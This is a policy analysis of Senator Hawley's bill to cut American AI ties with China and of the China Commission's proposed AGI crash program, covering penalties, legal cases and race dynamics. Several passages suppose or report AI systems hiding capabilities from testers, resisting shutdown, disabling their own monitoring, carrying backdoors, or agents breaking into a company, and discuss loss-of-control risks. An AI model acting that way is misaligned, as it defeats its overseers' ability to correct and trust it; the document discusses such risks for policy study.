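Senator Josh Hawley argued that Americans were funding China's progress in AI. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), published by his office, quotes him as saying that all money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States." He proposed "cutting China off from American ingenuity and halting the subsidization of CCP innovation" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He presented the issue purely as rivalry with China and did not mention the possibility that an AI system might escape its operators' control.

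He also blamed American companies. In a post on X quoted by Latin Times (2025), he called it "insane" to let companies like Microsoft help China develop AI. Five days later, he and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they attributed R1 to "dangerous failures of U.S. export controls". According to The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025), they blamed corporate lobbying for loopholes in those controls.

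Whether the decoupling bill would have stopped R1 depends on how DeepSeek built it, which was in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) reported that Lutnick told senators DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. If so, someone had probably broken existing law, and the bill would not have raised the penalty, because it uses that law's export penalties. The bill would have had more effect on chips that Nvidia could still legally sell to China. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. The bill's export ban could cover such answers, but the people collecting them would mostly be in China, where American prosecutors cannot reach them.

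In April 2025 a former Facebook executive told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had secretly helped China develop advanced AI. Hawley hoped that this would "make that bill urgent", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025). But as of July 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and no recorded action since its introduction, even though it went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley has a seat, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025).

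### What the bill would ban

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, contains three sets of prohibitions with different starting dates.

Section 3 would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property that originated in China, and exports of either to China, starting 180 days after enactment. The export ban also covers transfers within China. The bill takes its terms from the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, which defines such transfers as changes in the use or user of an item within one foreign country. A Shanghai company that sold its old American servers to another company in the city would therefore violate American law.

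Section 4 would add a chapter on research to the federal criminal code. It would bar a "United States person" from intentionally conducting AI research or development in China, or anywhere else for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese "entity of concern" or a Chinese national working for one. A separate clause would prohibit transferring "information relating to research" on AI to or from the same parties. United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and universities, and any company they control, such as a Chinese subsidiary. The section has no starting date, so it would presumably take effect on enactment.

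Section 5 deals with money. After one year, a United States person could not knowingly hold an interest in certain Chinese AI companies or lend to them. A company falls under this ban only if it meets two conditions. It must work on AI or sell products that incorporate such work, and it must also do one of the following:

- assist China's military-civil fusion strategy, under which the Communist Party puts civilian resources and expertise to military use;
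- assist in developing surveillance capabilities;
- be "implicated in human rights abuses", a phrase the bill does not define.

Hawley's press release omits the second condition and describes a ban on investing in Chinese AI generally. Gupta and Reddie also describe a blanket ban, although elsewhere they mention the human rights test and criticize the bill for not defining it. Under the bill, Americans could still own shares in a Chinese company that makes AI tutoring software and has no such ties. For the companies it does cover, the ban includes indirect holdings and derivatives and sets no minimum stake. It also applies to existing investments, which fund managers would have a year to sell.

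### How far the definitions reach

Section 3 applies to any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, whether or not the owner intends to use it that way. The bill's definition of technology starts from existing export law, which includes information in "tangible or intangible form", and adds hardware, software and services made to run AI, including memory, hard drives, operating systems and cloud computing. Many phones and laptops now have built-in AI assistants, so the import ban could plausibly block any that were assembled in Chinese factories, though Hawley presumably did not intend this.

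Intellectual property includes any work protected by American copyright. Read literally, the bill would ban importing a Chinese novel, because developers train models on books and the novel therefore "could be used to contribute to" AI.

The bill's definition of AI begins with one from a 2019 defense act, adds seven alternatives, and ends with a catch-all. The catch-all covers any other automated system or software that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, "collect data or observations" or otherwise interact with people. Gupta and Reddie argue that it would cover search engines, weather models and, inadvertently, all software in existence. That is only a slight exaggeration, since a spreadsheet aids decisions and a digital thermostat collects observations. The law firm McGuireWoods' *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI* quotes a narrower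 definition as the bill's, but the wording is Gupta and Reddie's summary. Hawley's later evaluation bill instead covers only the very largest systems.

Entities of concern include every college, university, other educational institution and research institute organized under Chinese law, and all government, Communist Party and military bodies. They also include any company organized, headquartered or mainly based in China, or whose shares trade mainly on a Chinese exchange. No military connection is required. The research chapter counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, so the University of Hong Kong is an entity of concern, and so is a European company whose shares trade mainly in Hong Kong. Section 3 lacks this clarification, which leaves some doubt about whether the trade bans cover Hong Kong. The drafting also shows signs of haste, since the list of hardware includes a "tenor processing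 unit", presumably a tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip.

### Penalties

Press reports often mixed up the bill's penalties, which differ by section.

| Section | Conduct | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Importing or exporting AI technology | If willful: $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Civil: $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
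| 4 | Research with Chinese entities, or transfer of research | $100 million for organizations and $1 million for individuals; loss of federal licenses, contracts, grants and benefits; five years without federal financial assistance |
| 5 | Holding or financing certain Chinese AI companies | If willful: $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Civil: $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

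Only section 4 sets its own penalties. The penalty figures for section 3 come from the U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision on export controls, and those for section 5 come from the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency.

The $100 million fine applies only to the research offense. Futurism and TechInformed wrongly attached it to importing or downloading Chinese AI, and McGuireWoods applied it to all three sections. *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, a 404 Media headline, was correct, but prison requires a willful violation, which generally means that the person knew the conduct was illegal. An American who downloaded a model without knowing this was illegal could still owe a civil fine. The maximum would be $300,000, because the alternative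 limit, twice the value of the transaction, is zero for a free download.

Section 4 contains no prison term, but it also allows the government to sue for a civil fine of the same size, plus three times its losses and legal costs. A university could therefore owe $200 million in fines for a single violation. Researchers could still face prison under section 3, which also treats technical information as "technology". Someone who emailed a model's design to a colleague in Beijing might have violated both sections.

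The bill would also add the research offense to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, which includes murder. A noncitizen convicted of an aggravated felony can be deported and loses most ways of contesting deportation. Elsewhere, federal law classes an offense with no prison term as an infraction, the lowest grade of offense. A permanent resident convicted of joint research with a Chinese university could lose the right to live in the United States, in addition to paying the fine a citizen would face.

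### Case 1: an American downloads Chinese model weights

The bill does not define importation, so a court would have to decide when downloading a Chinese model counts as importing it. Suppose the import ban is in force and an engineer in Ohio downloads the weights of a new DeepSeek model, which are software developed in China and contribute to AI capabilities. If the weights come from a server in China, the engineer has imported them. If they come from a server in Virginia, they were already in the country, and whoever put them there is the more natural importer.

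The bill does not ban possessing or using a Chinese model. The engineer could still legally run and modify the weights downloaded on day 179, and could pass them on to other Americans. Existing models would therefore keep circulating after it became illegal to import new ones.

The bill would be harder to apply to products with mixed origins. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 product on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If Cursor wanted to build on a later version of Kimi, it would have to import the weights, which would be illegal. But the bill has no rule for deciding whether a product was "developed or produced" in China if a company in Singapore did the same work and sold the result to Americans.

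Such a ban might not survive in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by Outlook India, thinks that an outright ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. Hawley's supporters could cite *TikTok v. Garland*, decided twelve days before he introduced his bill, in which the Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok because of the data that the app collected on Americans. That reasoning would help defend a ban on DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, but it applies poorly to model weights that run on a user's own computer and need not send data anywhere.

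Ordinary export law avoids some of this conflict because it generally bars the government from using its export-control powers on items protected by section 203(b) of the emergency powers act, which include most publications and other informational materials. Section 3 of the decoupling bill is a separate ban and does not repeat that limit.

### Case 2: an American laboratory tests a Chinese model

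An American laboratory that wanted to test whether a new Chinese model hides its abilities from testers or tries to avoid shutdown could do the research under section 4, provided that it worked alone. But bringing the model's weights into the country would violate section 3, even if the laboratory downloaded them from a European server, because the ban depends on where the model was developed. The laboratory could test only models it already had, which would soon be out of date.

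It could send its staff to London to test the model, since the bill bans research in China and with Chinese institutions, but not research on Chinese models in third countries. It seems odd to make Americans leave the United States to check whether a Chinese model is dangerous.

Suppose that the tests show the model disabling its own monitoring. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately before they publish, so that the developer can fix it. Here, telling the developer, the only company able to repair the model, would directly transfer research information to an entity of concern, and the laboratory could be fined up to $100 million. Publishing the result would be safer under section 4, which bans *direct* transfers to China, although a Chinese reader's download might still count as an export under section 3.

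In August 2025 a group of Hawley's Republican colleagues asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese open models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave differently) and other vulnerabilities, NC Political News reported. The group included Marsha Blackburn, who later cosponsored the evaluation bill. Section 3 has no exception for government testing. Nobody would prosecute the department for running such tests, but a contractor would want written permission. The bill's penalty clause mentions licenses, so the department might be able to issue one, but the bill sets out no procedure for doing so.

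### Case 3: two universities write a joint paper on AI safety

Under the bill, a Berkeley professor would commit an offense by starting work with a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing on a paper about detecting models that resist shutdown. Tsinghua is an entity of concern simply because it is a Chinese university. The project would count as research because it is a systematic study of AI, and working on it together would be collaboration. Each draft sent in either direction would also be a prohibited transfer.

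Neither a paper's purpose nor a plan to publish it affects whether the bill applies. A paper comparing American and Chinese liability law might fall outside the bill because it is arguably research on law and not on AI, but a technical safety paper would not.

If Berkeley took part, it could be fined up to $100 million. It would also forfeit its federal licenses, contracts and grants, including those for cancer research and astronomy, and would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. For a large research university, these losses would be much worse than the fine. Tsinghua and its professor would not be liable under section 4 because they are not United States persons.

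Even if the two professors worked separately and only read each other's papers, that might be illegal under section 3. A Chinese paper on AI is a copyrighted work that could contribute to AI capabilities, so importing it would be illegal if a court read the text literally. The collaboration would become legal under section 4 if the Chinese professor moved to a university in Singapore, because the ban covers Chinese nationals only if they work for or on behalf of an entity of concern.

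### Cooperation on loss of control

The bill has no exemption for research, including safety research, so the same rules apply to methods for keeping AI under control as to methods for making it more powerful.

The bill would hurt Americans most if they are right to worry about loss of control. Suppose that agents from a Chinese developer broke into an American company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The American engineers who studied the attack would want to tell the developer how its agents had behaved so that it could stop them, but they would first need a lawyer to tell them whether their analysis was "information relating to research" of AI. The bill also has no exception for scientific meetings between the two countries or talks between governments, although courts would probably not apply it to officials carrying out their government's policy.

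A supporter could answer that no clear line separates safety research from other AI research. Training models on human feedback began partly as a safety method and became one of the techniques that made chatbots good enough to sell. A test for dangerous biological knowledge can also show its user how to get that knowledge out of a model. An exemption for "safety" would therefore invite researchers to relabel their work. This is a good argument against a broad exemption, but a much weaker one against an exemption limited to warnings, incident reports and published test results. The narrower exemption would let an American laboratory tell DeepSeek that its model had disabled a monitor, without teaching DeepSeek how to build a better model.

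### Objections from science and law

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, doubt that decoupling is technically possible. Nearly all AI development relies on open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. Gupta and Reddie found contributions from Chinese researchers and companies in PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, in the mathematics library NumPy, and in vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. An American company would have to find and remove that code, or at least stop installing new versions that contained more of it. The federal government has required lists of software components since 2021 but still struggles to establish where code comes from. If an American posted code online, a download by a Chinese university could also count as an export.

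They also object that the bill would end decades of protection for fundamental research, meaning basic science that researchers intend to share openly. The protection comes from NSDD-189, a Reagan-era presidential directive. Congress can override a directive by statute, so NSDD-189 doesn't legally block the bill, but the objection still raises a serious question about whether the bill is wise.

Their figures on joint research need some care. Gupta and Reddie report that 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while only 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. They infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. But each joint paper belongs to both countries' totals. If the two percentages cover the same body of papers,

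0.19 × American papers = 0.10 × Chinese papers

so China simply publishes about 1.9 times as many. The figures tell us nothing about who approached whom. They do support the authors' larger point, because a ban on joint papers would affect nearly a fifth of American output and only a tenth of China's.

American companies would also lose their laboratories in China. Gupta and Reddie cite the Swin Transformer, a prize-winning image-recognition model from Microsoft Research Asia, and point out that Microsoft owns what its laboratories there produce. Section 4 would forbid such work. Given his complaint about Microsoft, Hawley would probably regard this as a success, since these laboratories also train Chinese engineers who may later join Chinese companies.

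The bill's effect on Chinese students in America is less clear than critics suggest. Gupta and Reddie ask whether universities that host them would be liable for "aiding and abetting". Section 4 covers Chinese nationals who work for or on behalf of an entity of concern, so a doctoral student who works only for Berkeley falls outside it. But many students keep working with their old universities to finish papers, and those students would be at legal risk. Anyone who showed them source code might be too, because the U.S. Code defines exports to include releasing code to a foreign person in the United States.

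Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue and technology exchange" with China. Gupta and Reddie add that the government would struggle to enforce it, because the Justice and Commerce teams that would monitor compliance are already thinly staffed. The bill would still do harm if weakly enforced, because universities and large companies tend to obey laws that threaten their federal funding. A hobbyist downloading a model at home would probably take the risk.

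### What a supporter could reply

The best argument for the bill is that narrower rules failed. The United States had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years, yet a Chinese company matched a leading American model about four months after that model's release. If chips, cloud services, published methods and trained people can partly replace one another, then blocking one leads Chinese companies to rely more on the others. A broad definition would also prevent companies from designing products that fall just outside the rule, as Nvidia had done with chips for the Chinese market.

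An American university also cannot be sure that its Chinese partner's work will remain civilian, since military-civil fusion aims to put civilian research to military use. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2025), Republican senators cited reports that American officials believed DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support to China's military". Americans also lose less by being unable to test Chinese models if no test can show that a model is safe. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, argued in a July 2026 letter that these models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

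This reply works best for hardware, hosted services and unpublished know-how, which China could not otherwise get, or could get only more slowly. It works badly for published research, because Chinese scientists would still find ways to read American papers, while law-abiding Americans would give up both Chinese papers and Chinese co-authors. Cotton's point about audits is correct but incomplete, because a test that cannot prove a model safe can still find it dangerous, and other countries will keep using Chinese models whatever Americans do.

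Prosecutors would probably use common sense and leave novels, thermostats and safety papers alone. But a university's lawyers have to advise on what the bill's text permits, and with every federal grant at stake, they would tell the professor at Berkeley not to start.

Cotton asked for much less than Hawley. He wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, and to impose strict export controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment. The House committees' report of November 2026 similarly recommended bans for federal systems, contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, according to agency copy in Al-Ahed News, *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*. Neither proposal would imprison anyone for downloading a model at home. Rules on government purchasing also avoid most of the First Amendment problem, because private citizens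 can still use the models they like.

Hawley could have answered many of his critics by exempting published research and extending section 5's test (military, surveillance or human rights ties) to universities. As of July 2026, the Senate bill had no amendments on file.

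## Reach AGI before China: the Commission's recommendation

Two months before Hawley introduced his decoupling bill, which was meant to slow China down, the Commission urged Congress to speed the United States up. It sent its annual report to congressional leaders on 19 November 2024, according to the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

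Dean Ball, who later criticized the evaluation bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that this item caused "every AI policy researcher's phone to light up simultaneously." He found little else of interest in the report.

### What the program would involve

The recommendation is a short paragraph with two bullet points in the Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Besides matching people in all cognitive domains, AGI as the commissioners define it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The addition changes the goal. A system that merely equaled people would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. (Early press accounts, such as the one by The Washington Times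 (2024), have "usurp" in place of "surpass", probably a slip that the Commission later corrected.)

The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to use it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies can normally commit only funds that Congress has already appropriated, often for a single year. A data center takes longer than a year to plan, build and fill with chips. A company with a five-year federal contract could borrow against it and order equipment early.

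Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A DX rating gives an order priority over other orders but provides no funding, although MeriTalk described it as giving AI programs top funding and resources.

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most military orders have a DO rating and take precedence over unrated commercial orders. DX orders take precedence over both. Suppose an electrical transformer factory has an unrated order from a city utility, a DO order from a Navy shipyard and a DX order from an AGI data center. If it cannot meet all three delivery dates, it must serve the data center first and the utility last. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so the company selling it steel has to make the same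 choice. In 2007 the Pentagon used a DX rating to get mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq faster.

This could help data centers get transformers, turbines and cooling equipment sooner, because American factories make them. It would help less with advanced chips, because most of them come from factories in Taiwan, where American priority rules don't apply. The wording is also very broad. All DX orders rank equally, so if the Pentagon gave the rating to everything in an "ecosystem", AI companies would have no priority over each other or over the few weapons programs that already have the rating.

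The commissioners did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. They also did not say whether the government or the contractor that built the system would own it. Their two specific measures amount to a large procurement program with private companies, much less than the Manhattan Project, in which the Army owned the plants and the bombs.

### The commissioners' case

The Commission opens the chapter by arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Commissioner Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power." A year later, the commissioners wrote that the leader in quantum technology and AI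 would "gain asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting", according to the Commission's *Recommendations* page.

They also pointed out that China has run crash programs before. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 after a national effort called Project 596, and state programs begun in 1986 and 1997 helped produce a quantum telephone network and a computer that was for a time the world's fastest. Beijing could start a similar program for AGI without first having to persuade shareholders.

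Supporters could argue that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead because AGI could do AI research, so that country would improve its systems faster. Suppose China reaches AGI six months after the United States, and AGI doubles the speed of progress. By then, the United States has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, which might be enough for a large military advantage. But China would then speed up too, and could match each American system six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the United States uses those six months to stop China, or if its advantage compounds in some way that China's cannot. The idea of a decisive first-mover advantage therefore gives a rival good reason to be afraid, which matters for some of the objections below.

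### The evidence that China is racing

Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the term does not appear in the chapter's key findings on AI. The commissioners found that China was making rapid progress and wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems, data processing and "cognitive warfare". They also found that China was having "mixed success", and that the United States led in computing power, cloud services and models and, together with its partners, in advanced chips. These findings give reason to worry about Chinese military AI, but they do not show that Beijing had chosen AGI as a goal or was close to it.

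The chapter drew on consultations with experts, open sources and a hearing on 1 February 2024 that Helberg co-chaired with Commissioner Michael Wessel. The Commission's transcript of the hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), covers a broad subject. According to CSET's copy of the testimony, a CSET witness reviewed investment trends, the main institutions behind China's commercial AI, and the effect of American limits on investment. Two researchers from RAND, a think tank, spoke about quantum technology and about generative AI in Chinese influence operations. The testimony was useful on industrial and military competition, but a claim that a government has secretly or openly committed itself to AGI needs evidence about its plans.

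The day after the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the commissioners had not substantiated the claim that China was racing to AGI. He also argued that announcing an American race could provoke the Chinese race the commissioners feared.

There is better evidence than the key findings contain, but it is mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called in one sentence for attention both to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. The Chinese term can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and the chief executive of Alibaba spoke in September 2025 of building superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are therefore clearly trying, but a company's ambition is weaker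 evidence of a state program, just as OpenAI's mission statement was not American policy.

China's plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI devices and agents through the economy, including 90 percent adoption by 2030. Chan concluded in written testimony for an April 2026 House committee hearing that "the United States would hold the decisive advantage" if computing power and the race to AGI decided the contest.

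*Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by the Commission's researchers, describes a similar strategy. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about factories. Open models reduce the computing power that Chinese companies need to deploy AI. Wider deployment in manufacturing produces industrial data that American companies do not have. On this account, China could gain an advantage in its physical economy even if American controls on training compute succeeded. An American AGI program would not directly prevent that either.

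Lovely was right about the evidence in the key findings, but later events have weakened the comforting conclusion some readers drew from his article. DeepSeek released R1 two months after he wrote. By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee had attributed the spread of Chinese models in the American economy partly to their near-frontier performance. By then, the Commission's *Research* page also listed a bulletin on proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, which the Chinese government presumably regards as strategic. China now looks like a serious competitor near the frontier, with companies that want AGI and a government that mostly wants applications.

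The Manhattan Project itself shows a risk of acting under this kind of uncertainty, which is that a program built to win a race may be hard to stop when the race turns out not to exist. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up on a large-scale effort in 1942, and Allied investigators established in late 1944 that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the program continued until it had a weapon.

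### Can anyone win a race to superintelligence?

Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's key findings mention loss of control. The commissioners want the government to acquire a system better than the best human minds at every task, but the recommendation doesn't require testing it, containing it or being able to switch it off, and doesn't mention protecting it from theft.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to. The reason is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They accept this for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from it:

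- A rival that expects to lose its ability to defend itself has a motive to attack before the leader finishes.
- A system powerful enough to defeat a great power is powerful enough to do terrible harm if its operators cannot control it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how.
- If they do control it, the small group in charge could also overpower its own country's courts, legislature and voters.

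A country that wins the race to AGI without a war still has to keep control of the AI. Even if it does, its democracy may be left at the mercy of whoever runs the project.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning the race but will race if it expects the other to. Supporters of a race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

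Some illustrative numbers (not theirs) show the difference. Let mutual restraint be worth 4 to a country, racing alone 3, a race by both 2, and restraint while the rival races 0. If the country believes the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two thirds. Now raise the value of racing alone from 3 to 5, because victory seems both possible and safe. The condition becomes 4*p* > 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and no probability satisfies it. The policy dispute therefore turns largely on one number, the value of winning, and that depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of what it has built.

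The commissioners could reply that two thirds is too much trust to place in Beijing. The chapter accuses China of industrial policies that "ran counter to the letter and spirit of WTO rules", and a broken promise about superintelligence would do more damage than a broken trade rule. That is a good reason to require verification, but a weak reason not to seek an agreement at all. Large AI projects need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to monitor than most software. The Commission itself proposed in 2025 that the Commerce Department require tracking technology on export-controlled advanced chips. Its aim was to catch smugglers, but similar technology could help verify an agreement.

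Another reply is that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024) partly on these grounds. He is right that a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead cannot. But a lead helps safety only if someone is willing to use the time for safety work, and the Commission's program has no rule that would require its managers to slow down. Their instructions would be to advance "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The commissioners didn't propose tying funding to control tests, with a duty to pause after a failure, which would address much of Katzke and Futerman's second danger.

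### A visible program and the risk of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the rivalry between states but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They question whether a rival would stand by while the United States built a system that could dominate it.

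Hendrycks and his colleagues expect that China would not stand by while the United States pursued such a project. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then use cyberattacks to quietly degrade a training run, and as a last resort attack power plants or data centers. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both sides from bidding for dominance. A huge government facility with an announced goal of superintelligence would be an obvious target. They still want the United States to make its own chips, keep weapons-capable AI away from terrorists and compete with China economically, but without declaring a bid for an AI monopoly.

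In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether this kind of deterrence would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but governments would struggle to tell when a rival's AI project had advanced far enough to warrant a strike. They might strike too early or too late, or hit one data center while the work continued in another. These are serious problems for deterrence by sabotage, but they do little to support the Commission's recommendation, because a rival that cannot tell how advanced a project is may be more likely to overreact to it.

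A better reply for the Commission is that American companies have already built enormous data centers that could be targets, and no one has bombed them, even though the companies say openly that they want AGI or superintelligence. A federal contract would not make the data centers easier to see, but it would change what a Chinese planner could assume about who would own the resulting AI and what it was for, particularly if the law creating the program called it a race. Congress could avoid some of this danger by funding the same chips and power plants under a less provocative name.

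Theft might be a greater practical problem than sabotage. The Soviet Union learned much about the American atomic bomb from spies at Los Alamos, and tested its own in 1949. The House committees concluded in 2026 that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, American spending on a crash program with weak security would speed up China's progress toward AGI as well as America's.

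Money is also less scarce for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. In a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, Deborah Stine put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is somewhat over $30 billion today. Chan cites an estimate, reported by Reuters, that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The government could still help with electricity, permits and secrecy, but supporters of the recommendation would have to explain what another few billion dollars would achieve.

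### What Congress did, and what the Commission recommended next

No bill or appropriation appears to have created the AGI program by early December 2026. The Commission's recommendations "are often not acted upon", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. Congress did set up a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, but only for planning.

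The Commission's nine public key recommendations of 2025 do not repeat its call for an AGI program. A tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex and could include a version of the program. The only urgent goal in the public recommendations is for quantum computing, where the commissioners want significant funding to achieve "Quantum First" by 2030.

On AI, they turned to chip controls and proposed replacing a "sell" model with a "rent" model. Chinese customers could no longer buy some American chips that current rules allow them to have. Above a performance threshold, they could only use the chips through the cloud, under a license exception that would require providers to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. A provider can cut off access if a customer turns out to work for the Chinese military, but nobody can recall a chip already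 in China. Hawley's decoupling bill would forbid renting too, because it covers cloud computing as well as hardware.

The Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) also recommends a single agency for export controls and sanctions, which are now spread over several departments. Commissioners Mike Kuiken, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, and Leland Miller, an appointee of Speaker Johnson, discussed the case for it in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. They conceded that setting it up would probably take several years.

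In 2026 the commissioners again concentrated on China's access to chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC story, they reported that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese companies were using such chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this remote use at about the same time. The commissioners judged that the gap in computing power between the United States and China was still significant, mainly because of American export restrictions. If so, the restrictions were achieving part of the AGI program's purpose at much lower cost.

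Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations mentions no AGI program. Under the recommendations, exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that a sale would not use up manufacturing or AI capacity the United States needs, including advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress had dropped a year earlier, had a similar purpose.

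The Commission also wanted independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models in designated uses, such as critical infrastructure and work with sensitive personal data. This was its closest proposal to the evaluation bill, but the stated concern is data security and cybersecurity. The requirement would apply only to Chinese models, so an American model that evaded shutdown would need no assessment. The proposal would also be hard to combine with the decoupling bill, which would make it illegal for an assessor to import the Chinese model.

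### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's recommendation. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The Energy Department, which runs the mission, inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge from the Manhattan Project. In a May 2025 post, it had called AI "the next Manhattan Project".

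The resemblance is mostly in the language. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a shared platform, train AI models on the data, and build agents that can propose and test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The order does not mention AGI. For example, a model that predicts how a new alloy behaves under radiation would be a success for the Genesis Mission but contribute little to the Commission's goal of reaching AGI.

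| | Manhattan Project | The Commission's AGI program | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An atomic bomb | AGI before China | AI for scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | The Army, universities and industrial contractors | AI, cloud and data center companies | The Energy Department's laboratories, with company partners |
| Money | About $22 billion in 2008 dollars | No figure | Existing appropriations; over $320 million announced in December 2025 |
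| Legal basis | Wartime powers and concealed appropriations | New legislation | An executive order under existing law |

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so this one depends on what Congress provides. The closest thing to a dedicated appropriation is section 50404 of the budget reconciliation act of July 2025, passed before the order. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to begin "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. That is about 0.5 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. The term "self-improving" is ambitious for that budget, because the evaluation bill includes an AI's capacity to change its own functions among its conditions for superintelligence.

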